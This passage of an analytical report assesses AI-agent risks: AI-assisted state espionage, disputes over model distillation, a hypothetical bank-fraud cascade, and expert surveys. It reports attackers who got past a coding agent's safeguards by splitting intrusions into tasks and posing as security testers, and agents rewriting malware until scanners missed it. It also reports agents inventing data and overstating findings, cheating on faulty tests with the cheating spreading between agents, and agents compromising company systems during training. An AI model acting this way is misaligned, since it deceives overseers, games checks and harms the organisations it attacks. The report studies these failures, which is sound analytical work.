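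Electricity use is the easiest part of the environmental damage to measure. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and projected that this would more than double by 2030. The total includes video streaming, online storage and everything else data centres do, so agents' share is unknown and in 2024 was probably small. That share could grow quickly, because an agent runs its model again at every step. A 20-step task needs at least 20 runs, and the text the model reads usually gets longer each time.

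## Relations between states: espionage carried out with AI agents

States have begun to spy with AI agents, and this is the best-documented geopolitical risk on this map. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its coding agent to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. In September 2026, it described an operation linked to Russia and gave more evidence. No government appears to have publicly retaliated for the 2025 campaign. The AI dispute that set two governments against each other in 2026 was about Chinese companies copying American models.

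### The campaign of 2025

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions and did not name the victims.

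The group used Claude Code, an agent that Anthropic sells to programmers. The group wrote software that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of the agent. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security companies that were testing defences. Such tests are legal and common, so the requests alone gave the model little basis for distinguishing an attack from an authorised test.

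People chose the targets and later decided whether to move from studying a network to breaking into it, whether to use stolen login details to go further, and which data to take. The agents did nearly everything in between, including sorting the stolen data by its likely intelligence value.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but it does not define the unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and a person five to 20 minutes. The human share of the time was between about 1 and 14 per cent in both examples, though people made all the decisions about whom to attack. These measures leave out the work of building the software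 that ran the campaign.

The agent also often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle has probably shrunk, because newer models have since broken into a hardened simulated network without help.

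### What outsiders could check

Security researchers quickly criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the addresses of an attacker's servers. Other organisations use these traces to search their own records for the same intruder, and without them outsiders had little way to confirm the intrusions. Anthropic also did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which first described thousands of requests per second and now describes thousands of requests, often several per second.

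Anthropic says it gave information to the authorities, industry partners and, where appropriate, the affected organisations. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, accepted that people had put a lot of work into building the attack software. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied any Chinese involvement.

Anthropic had mixed incentives in disclosing the campaign. It sells AI that companies can use for cyber defence, and it used the disclosure to recommend that use. But it also had to admit that spies had fooled its safeguards, which it is unlikely to have made up. Its report that the campaign happened is therefore credible, but only Anthropic's own account supports the 80 to 90 per cent figure and the link to the Chinese state. Mohanty cites this one case to call the weaponisation of agents "fact, not fiction", which is fair for espionage. Mohanty also argues that the same abilities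 would transfer directly to military operations, but the paper documents no case of this.

### Russian espionage in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the best-documented state use of agents in 2026. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A group with at least one Russian-speaking operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks. Anthropic's attribution matches public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

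The group took email records from at least eight organisations and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the product's design, including details of a model the maker had not announced. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

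Agents helped at every stage. In particular, they checked whether security products recognised the group's malicious programs and, when one did, altered and rebuilt the program until it went undetected. Defenders normally gain time by learning to recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker then has to write new ones, but this group had largely automated the rewriting.

The case is easier to check than the 2025 one because Anthropic published indicators this time, and Microsoft had already described the group's use of hotel Wi-Fi networks in July 2026. A person still made each targeting decision. Anthropic points out that in several of the most serious break-ins it investigated, a human directed every step, so the share of work that AI does is a poor guide to the harm.

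In another of Anthropic's cases, it is hard to tell whether a state was involved. A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, used agents against about 50 organisations, including foreign government agencies. It also ran 13 agents on a schedule to collect public material that matched the interests of state intelligence. Yet two of its members were undergraduates, and most of the hands-on hacking was against targets inside China. The group's members could have been contractors, recruits in training or ambitious students, and Anthropic does not say that the state directed them.

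### When spying becomes a dispute between states

States spy on one another constantly, and international law does not clearly forbid it. An intrusion becomes a geopolitical matter when a government blames another state for it and responds, and it becomes dangerous when each response provokes a stronger one. In December 2020, for example, investigators discovered that intruders had entered American government networks through software from the company SolarWinds. Four months later, the United States blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. Russia expelled ten Americans in return.

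The 2025 campaign did not get that far. A company made the attribution, and a company can ban accounts but cannot expel diplomats.

Agents could make attribution harder by giving small groups abilities that used to require a large organisation. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who, working alone with agents, pursued 42 political and media organisations and their suppliers in spring 2026 and got inside at least 14. These were probably easier targets than the ones in the 2025 campaign, and Anthropic selects its most notable cases. Still, it concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter:

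odds that a state did it = prior odds × (share of state attacks that look sophisticated / share of other attacks that look sophisticated)

If AI agents help non-state attackers carry out more sophisticated attacks, sophistication will become weaker evidence that a state was responsible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that states carry out 10 per cent of attacks, and that 80 per cent of their attacks look sophisticated, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else's. An attack that looks sophisticated then has about a 64 per cent chance of being a state's work. If agents raise the 5 per cent to 40 per cent, that chance falls to about 18 per cent. Investigators would then have to rely more on other clues, such as what the thieves took and who would want it.

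AI agents could also make espionage easier to deny. The activist ran the whole campaign on stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners, and a state could do the same. But an attacker who uses a commercial model leaves a record with its provider, which is how Anthropic could describe the Russian operation in such detail. That record would not exist if the attacker downloaded an open-weight model and ran it privately.

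A government might also blame its AI agent by saying that the agent had exceeded its orders, though no state appears to have tried this. The excuse looks weak in law, because a state is responsible for its officials even when they exceed their authority, and an official would have deployed the agent. But no court has ruled on this.

Speed is a third concern. A US National Security Agency press release (NSA, 2026) supports the general claim that attackers are using AI to automate intrusions from start to finish. In one criminal case that Anthropic investigated, the intruders went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. This evidence is about break-ins and does not show that governments respond to one another any faster.

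Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva argue in a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, that agents could draw states into a conflict. The risk is still theoretical. An attacking agent might learn that more aggressive attacks get it further into a network, while a defending agent might learn that striking back works better than blocking. Without human oversight, the two could escalate into attacks with real-world consequences. As a precedent for harmful interaction between machines, they cite the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms that reacted to one another contributed to a 15-minute crash in the US stock market.

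The comparison is imperfect because trading firms had already authorised their algorithms to trade, whereas there is no public evidence that any state lets an agent retaliate abroad without approval. Spies also usually want to go unnoticed, which discourages aggressive tactics. The argument is more convincing for sabotage than for espionage, and it would be much stronger if states automated the decision to strike back.

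### A foreign power grid

The map gives the example of non-state actors using agents to disrupt a foreign country's energy grids, but there appears to be no public record of anything like this. Hackers have cut off electricity before, notably in Ukraine in December 2015, when about 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. But that attack happened long before today's agents, and the United States and Britain blame it on Russian military intelligence. The unidentified intruder at the Monterrey water utility got no further than a login page.

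In the closest of Anthropic's 2026 cases, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, broke into an energy company and claimed that they could remotely control the charging of electric cars in customers' homes. Anthropic does not confirm the claim or give the number of chargers. A home charger commonly draws about 7 kilowatts, so switching 100,000 of them at once would change demand by about 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station. The criminals wanted money, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they tried to disrupt the grid.

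The political part of the example is more plausible. After the Colonial Pipeline shutdown in 2021, President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was behind the attack, but that Russia had some responsibility to deal with criminals on its territory. If agents allow more groups to carry out such attacks, more governments could be drawn into disputes that none of them started.

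### The dispute over copying American models

Chinese companies' use of American models has caused a much more open dispute. It is about distillation, which Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, defines as prompting a model to produce outputs that can be used to train a different model. Developers often do this legitimately, for instance to make a smaller and cheaper version of their own model. The American complaint is that Chinese companies do it to rivals' models without permission, often through fake accounts.

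Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers an early official accusation, which the White House made in April. TechRadar reports that the State Department also sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in a joint advisory (2026): DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that copying is the core of how they develop AI.

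The agencies add that the Chinese government was probably aware of this. Knowing about an activity is much less than directing it, so this accusation is weaker than Anthropic's claim that a state-sponsored group ran the 2025 espionage campaign.

Two days later, Anthropic published its own counts of exchanges with Claude that it attributes to copying. They cover different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare (the averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume all 92 days from May to July):

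| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

By comparison, Toner cites an earlier Anthropic disclosure of a combined 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic competes with these companies. Also, not every exchange is a new training example. During one ten-day period, for instance, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected.

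Some details of the government's case conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released it only in September 2025. They also say the copying helped train DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025, before most of the American models on the list existed. They may have meant later versions of R1, but that would not explain the inclusion of Sonnet 4.5. Such errors are a reason to want the underlying evidence, though they do not refute the accusation.

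*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (Reuters, 2026) provides some independent support. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic models on the output of American ones.

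China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral, common technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accused the United States of trying to preserve a monopoly on computing power and data. It had already made the point about American companies in July, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

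The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and American developers are poorly placed to complain, since authors and publishers have sued them for training on copyrighted work without permission. But anyone can download and build on many Chinese models, whereas Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. In its statement, the ministry also does not address the most damaging allegation, that companies used false identities and stolen payment cards to get access, which would be fraud whether or not distillation itself is acceptable.

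The copying has also exposed private data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers. Some of DeepSeek's forwarded requests contained working login details for a Russian government database, and others came from engineers building a case-management system for Chinese police. In the map's example of national harm, citizens' data flows to a foreign AI provider. Here, sensitive Russian and Chinese government data reached an American provider, apparently without the knowledge of the people who typed it in.

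### Who gains when models spread

The map lists concentration of resources as a geopolitical risk. Mohanty argues that countries without access to advanced AI could lose the ability to provide public services at scale, do scientific research and participate fully in the world economy. From this point of view, copying has the benefit of spreading abilities that would otherwise stay with a few American companies. A ministry in a poorer country that downloads a free Chinese model may not care how the developer trained it.

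Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues that the abilities of copied models may not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation. Anthropic objects to copying on safety grounds. In its research, a model trained on a stronger model's answers gained dangerous abilities even when those answers had little to do with dangerous subjects, and the stronger model's safeguards did not carry over. Kratsios and Anthropic both have an interest in discouraging copying, but the objection about safeguards would also apply to a copy made with permission.

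Copying also does little for countries that lack both the chips and the engineers to train and run large models. They would have more bargaining power with two foreign suppliers instead of one, but they would still depend on foreign suppliers.

### Rules and talks

No international treaty appears to deal specifically with AI agents, but existing rules apply to the states that use them. UN members agree that international law covers what states do in cyberspace. In 2015 they endorsed voluntary norms under which a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let anyone use its territory for wrongful cyber acts. These rules apply whether a person or an agent carries out the attack. The norms would cover the map's power-grid example fairly well, but they do not clearly prohibit espionage like that of 2025 or 2026.

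Newer agreements on AI mostly avoid security. The Council of Europe's convention on AI (2024) exempts activities that protect national security, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, set up in 2025, covers only non-military uses. The UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) should help police pursue criminals across borders, so it would be more useful against a criminal group like ShinyHunters than against an intelligence service.

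Technical cooperation has addressed agents more directly. Government AI safety institutes from several countries have tested agents together, although China does not belong to their network. Boulanin and colleagues point out that no framework requires or even enables companies to test how their agents interact with other companies' agents. They propose neutral test environments, which the institutes' network, the UN's telecommunications agency or an industry body could coordinate.

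Mohanty acknowledges that some major powers categorically oppose multilateral governance of AI, but considers coordination unavoidable because agents' payments, data and cyber operations cross borders. Coordination would be useful for that reason, but it may not happen, since states have spied across borders for centuries without agreeing to stop.

A narrower agreement between the United States and China may be more realistic. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A similar promise about retaliation in cyberspace would be hard to verify, but it would address the escalation that Boulanin and colleagues fear. According to Xinhua, the two countries' leaders have agreed to a government dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry mentioned the dialogue in the same statement in which it promised "resolute countermeasures"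 if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies over distillation, so that dispute could easily disrupt the talks.

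## How one failure could spread: a bank fraud followed through all five levels

In Mohanty's hypothetical fraud, a retail bank uses three connected agents. The onboarding agent verifies new customers' identities, the credit agent decides who gets credit, and the transaction agent sends the money. A foreign attacker finds a flaw in the onboarding agent's workflow and uses it to open accounts for people who do not exist. The credit agent relies on the verification and approves credit for them. The transaction agent then sends large sums out of the country before any human notices, and identity data from the bank ends up on servers abroad.

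Mohanty presents this as a cascade through all five levels, along "plausible, observable and measurable" paths. The fraud inside the bank is plausible, but the harm goes further only if several other things happen, most of which have little to do with agents.

### What each level requires

| Level | Harm in the bank fraud | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | The bank loses the money and may have to stop opening accounts while it investigates | The credit agent accepts the onboarding agent's verdict, and the payments leave before anyone objects |
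| Individual | Criminals get real customers' identity documents and can impersonate them | The attacker can read existing customers' records as well as create false ones |
| National | The state loses control over a large amount of its citizens' identity data, or payments stop working for many people | The bank is very large, or many banks use the same flawed agent |
| Societal | People lose trust in online banking | The public hears about the fraud and blames the whole system, not one bank |
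| Geopolitical | Two governments argue over the money, the data or the suspects | Investigators trace the attack to a country whose government took part or refuses to help |

Individuals are harmed only if a second failure lets the attacker steal real customers' identity data, because the fake applicants don't exist and have no privacy to lose. A flaw that lets an attacker submit false applications does not necessarily let them read other people's files. If the onboarding agent can open every customer's documents, one flaw might allow both. If it can open only the application it is working on, the bank could lose a lot of money while its customers' data stays safe.

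The geopolitical harm depends on Mohanty's starting assumption that the attacker is foreign, which means the fraud crosses a border before any agent makes a mistake. The agents' trust in one another increases the loss, which might make a government more willing to complain, but that trust does not cause the dispute.

Few frauds would meet all these conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the last four holds in one in five such frauds. If they were independent, only one fraud in 625 would reach every level (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). They are not independent, because a huge theft is more likely to affect many customers, make the news and involve foreign police. The true share would therefore be higher, though still small.

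### When the second check repeats the first

The credit agent's trust is the most important link inside the bank, and some simple arithmetic shows why. All the figures for the bank are invented. Suppose that criminals submit 1,000 false applications and that the onboarding agent misses 5 per cent of them. The number that receive credit is

false accounts with credit = 1,000 × 0.05 × r

where r is the share of the onboarding agent's misses that the credit agent also misses. If the credit agent makes its own independent check and also misses 5 per cent, two or three false accounts get credit (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5). If it simply accepts the first verdict, r is 100 per cent and 50 get credit. At €5,000 each, the bank loses about €12,500 in the first case and €250,000 in the second.

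Two checks by AI are unlikely to be fully independent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the Australian government report from August 2026, cites Kim and colleagues' study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. This suggests that models tend to make the same mistakes, but the figure is not r, because it leaves out cases where only one model was wrong. If r were 30 per cent, 15 false accounts would get credit. Using a different model for the second check should help, and using different evidence should help more. The same forged passport can fool both models, but a query to the passport office would probably expose the forgery.

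A fixed miss rate also understates the risk from a deliberate attacker. An attacker who finds a flaw in the onboarding agent can write every application to exploit it, so all 1,000 might pass the first check. An independent second check would still stop about 950 of them. If the second check simply accepted the first one's results, it would stop none, and the bank would lose €5 million.

Banks had this weakness before they had agents. A loan officer usually relies on a colleague's identity check, and criminals have long opened accounts under invented names. Agents mainly increase the scale of the problem. According to the Australian report, a flaw in an agent's specification is repeated in every copy of that agent, which doesn't happen with employees, who think for themselves. A forger who fools an onboarding agent can therefore use the same trick a thousand times overnight, while one who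 fools a clerk may still fail with the next.

The report often recommends structured handoffs, in which agents pass each other fixed fields rather than free text. These prevent misunderstandings, but a field that reads "identity verified: yes" can be false even if it is complete and correctly formatted. If the field also listed the evidence for that verdict, the credit agent could check some of it.

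Mohanty's rule of thumb for errors over many steps gives a 50 per cent chance of at least one error in 50 steps, if each step has a 1 per cent error rate. The correct formula gives about 39 per cent. Both apply to accidental errors, so neither measures what happens in this fraud, where the attacker causes the first error deliberately and the size of the loss depends on whether a later step catches it.

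### What a human reviewer would catch

Suppose the bank also has people review a random sample of new accounts. If they check a share s of the new accounts, and k of the new accounts are false, the chance that the sample includes at least one false account is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

| False accounts | Chance that a 2% sample includes one | Chance that a 10% sample includes one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 27% |
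| 50 | 64% | 99% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A small sample is therefore much better at revealing a large fraud than a small one. But revealing the fraud does not stop most of it. On average, a 2 per cent sample contains only one of the 50 false accounts, so the bank still has to find the other 49. If the transaction agent pays within seconds and people review accounts the next day, the money has already gone. Once a payment has reached another organisation, the bank cannot reverse it alone. Holding the first payment from each new account until the review is finished would make the sample much more useful, but it would annoy honest customers.

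The table's figures also depend on reviewers recognising every false account they see. If they recognise only half, the 2 per cent sample works like a 1 per cent sample, and its chance of exposing the 50 accounts falls from 64 to 39 per cent. Reviewers who approve hundreds of similar files may do even worse. A bank could test its reviewers in advance, as the Australian report suggests, by secretly adding known false cases to the queue and measuring how many they catch.

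### How errors and bad habits pass between agents

In one well-documented case, agents accepted one another's false information, although no money was involved. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. According to the Australian report, four of them were organising an event in mid-2025 when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with its name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, even though humans repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The mistake spread even though the agents ran on models from different developers.

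The report also cites Barrak's study of a small pipeline in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Both examples support Mohanty's assumption that a credit agent might not question what it receives.

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents could pass the test only by cheating, which their instructions prohibited, but they could instead submit correct code anyway or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94 per cent cheated,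 compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for one OpenAI model, but the other OpenAI models in the study also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat.

In one experiment, cheating spread even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the agents that saw these cheats in the record, 34 per cent went on to cheat themselves. A warning from an honest teammate worked better, at least if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. After the same warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label and 82 per cent if it was marked "accepted".

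Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. A bank could therefore probably reduce the risk by starting a new copy of the agent for each application.

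These rates might not apply to a bank. Honest work always failed the faulty test, which gave the agents an unusually strong reason to cheat. The rates also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The closest equivalent in banking would be a group of onboarding agents that share a log and have a target for completed files. If one skipped an address check and its file still passed, the others might start skipping it too.

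### When no agent checks the whole result

In Mohanty's bank, every agent could do its job as instructed without anyone being responsible for checking whether the borrower exists. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar problem by asking either a single agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

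Teams usually built less safe software than single agents did with the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Testing one agent alone, or a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will handle another task.

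The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice that it was harmful or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, but explained the recommender results less well. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, so a bank may not solve the problem by adding another agent. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a designated safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

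Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and used another Claude model to identify the three behaviours in the transcripts. Their results still suggest that a bank should ask who has both the job of checking the whole chain and the power to stop a payment.

### A real chain: the theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, a security failure at one company, Salesloft, exposed hundreds of others. Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent for sales and marketing. Drift needs access to its customers' other software, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. It gets this access through tokens, like the one the PocketOS agent found.

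Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to a law firm's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesloft issued a security alert on 20 August and cut the connection between Drift and Salesforce, but gave few details until Google described the campaign on 26 August (Infosecurity Magazine, *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

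The theft may have led to others. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the intruders looked especially for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. A company that had stored such a key in its Salesforce records could have lost control of another system. Google Threat Intelligence Group therefore advised Drift's customers to replace the credentials for every system connected to Drift and check those systems for intruders. Some affected companies believed the thieves also wanted customers' contact details for later attacks, which would extend the harm to individuals.

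The Drift theft resembles the bank fraud in that Salesforce's systems accepted a valid token, just as the credit agent accepts a completed identity check. The intruders therefore didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. But Drift's AI didn't make a mistake or take any harmful action, and the same theft could have happened with an ordinary program that held the same tokens. The theft is good evidence that the connections agents need can spread harm across organisations, but it doesn't support the claim that agents spread harm by trusting one another.

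Agents' own actions can also affect more than one company. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cyber security training and tests compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems without a human directing the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026).

### How common linked agents are

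Few companies seem to have connected their agents as Mohanty's bank has. The Australian report drew on consultations in mid-2026 with a selection of firms, including insurers and other financial companies. It found that firms rarely designed agents to coordinate, except in programming, and it found no firm that had deliberately linked agents from several business functions. Agents that dealt with customers usually had narrow tasks and strict limits. Some agents passed work along in stages, but often only one was active at a time, and it received all the original information rather than just a verdict. A credit agent in such a system could check the application itself.

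Stein (2026) is more sceptical about large-scale harm. *How are AI agents used?*, a March 2026 study of 177,436 publicly available tools for agents, describes the structural risks of agents as "mostly theoretical". These are the effects of agents replacing human operators on a large scale, such as an "agent bank run", in which many financial agents withdraw money at once. A fraud at one bank would mostly count as misuse, for which Stein cites real losses. Stein's scepticism therefore applies much more to the national and societal parts of Mohanty's cascade than to the theft itself.

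It is also a judgement based on earlier research rather than on the tool counts. Some of the conditions for a cascade do appear to be becoming more common. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse data, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of usage, which Stein estimates from downloads. The number of public tool packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

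Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a developer may try a tool once and never use it again. The data also leaves out private tools, which a bank would probably use for lending and payments. Stein did the work in collaboration with the Bank of England, which could ask banks directly about the systems missing from public data.

### Which links have happened

Most of the links in Mohanty's cascade have happened somewhere, but in separate cases and often without AI agents.

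| Link | Best evidence | Role of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| From one agent to another | The invented contact list in AI Village, and experiments on teams | Direct, but no known bank fraud |
| From one organisation to its clients and their customers | PocketOS, whose deleted database left car-rental firms without their bookings | Direct: an agent deleted the data |
| From one organisation to hundreds | The theft of Drift's tokens | Indirect: the agent's tokens gave access |
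| From an organisation to a nation | The shutdown of Colonial Pipeline in 2021 | None |
| From an organisation to relations between states | The SolarWinds intrusion and the expulsions that followed | None |
| From an organisation to trust across society | No clear case | Unknown |

The links inside and between organisations are therefore well supported. The links to nations and governments are real, but they depended on the victims being a major fuel supplier in one case and the American government in the other. A medium-sized bank that lost €5 million would probably cause neither kind of crisis, with or without agents.

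The complete cascade, in which agents' trust in one another turns one bank's fraud into harm at all five levels, is still conjecture. It could most realistically happen through a shared supplier. If 30 banks bought the same onboarding agent, one flaw could affect all of them in the same week, and each might see only a modest rise in bad loans. The UN panel says that no single organisation or country sees enough AI incidents to recognise every pattern. A financial regulator that collected reports from all 30 banks would be much more likely to notice that the bad loans had a common cause.

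## Who is most exposed and who is held responsible

Experts on AI risk consider users and the public most vulnerable, and mostly assign responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. The law only partly reflects this view. The EU makes software companies liable for some physical injuries, but in both the EU and India, a person whose data an agent leaked would normally go first to the organisation that deployed the agent.

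### How 272 experts divided vulnerability and responsibility

The survey by Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The survey covered 24 AI risks, but the experts mostly rated only those they knew well. As a result, 163 experts were qualified to rate the lack of transparency in AI systems and only 34 to rate environmental harm.

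For each risk, the experts scored how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors were, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also scored each actor's responsibility for addressing the risk, combining whether it ought to take the lead, whether it has the skills and resources to help, and how much it contributes to the harm.

| Actor | Usual vulnerability score | Usual responsibility score |
|---|---|---|
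| Users of AI | 4–5 | At most 3 |
| People affected by AI that others use | 4–5 | 2–3 |
| Developers of general-purpose models | 3–4 | 4–5 |
| Suppliers of computing power and data | 2 | Comparatively low |

Governments, regulators and standards bodies also usually scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. Deployers scored in between. The experts considered the information, finance and national security sectors the most vulnerable. Health care scored 4 for loss of privacy.

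Other industries have similar mismatches. Airline passengers are the most vulnerable to a faulty aircraft, but they rely on manufacturers and regulators to prevent one. Saeri and colleagues argue that aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to make the responsible parties act, while AI has few equivalents. A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the loss itself, while other people get most of the benefit.

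The experts agreed most about who is extremely vulnerable. By the study's definition, they reached consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings with a median of 5, compared with 14 per cent of those with a median of 3. Better evidence might settle some disputes about vulnerability, but disputes about responsibility are partly about values. A high responsibility score therefore shows who the experts think should act, not who has a legal duty to act.

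The panel was also not representative of the people it considered most vulnerable. Of the experts who gave their region, 79 per cent were from Europe or North America and only two were from Africa. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. Banks deploy AI and could benefit if experts blame developers. The researchers say the bank did not influence the results, and they have published their data.

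### What the probabilities mean

The survey also asked how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Three of the risks closely match entries on Mohanty's map.

Weapons and cyberattacks had a 21 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments added no new safeguards, and 12 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective measures. For the concentration of power and resources, the figures were 18 and 11 per cent. Inequality and unemployment had an 11 per cent chance of causing one even with these measures.

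These figures are averages of expert opinion, not measurements of how often harm occurs. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked each expert to divide 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A few very worried experts can raise the average considerably. If nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and a tenth puts it at 80 per cent, the average is 12.5 per cent, though none of the ten gave that figure. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

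The estimates are for AI in general, so they can't show how much of the danger comes from agents. The "weapons and cyberattacks" category, for instance, includes biological weapons and autonomous drones. The experts also answered before agents broke into the hardest of the UK's simulated networks.

The threshold for a catastrophe is uneven too. If two million workers each lost a year's salary of $50,000, the total would be $100 billion. That would be a serious loss for those workers, but few would consider it as bad as a million deaths. A percentage for unemployment and one for weapons may therefore describe very different events.

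The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. The categories overlap, so the risks can't be treated as independent, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the estimates into a single figure. Assuming independence would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 85 per cent or more (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85).

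The survey is good evidence that specialists take these risks seriously, but weaker evidence of how large the risks are or how they rank. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 15 to 28 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and 12 to 25 per cent for the concentration of power. They overlap, so the order of these two risks is uncertain.

### One hospital leak, sorted four ways

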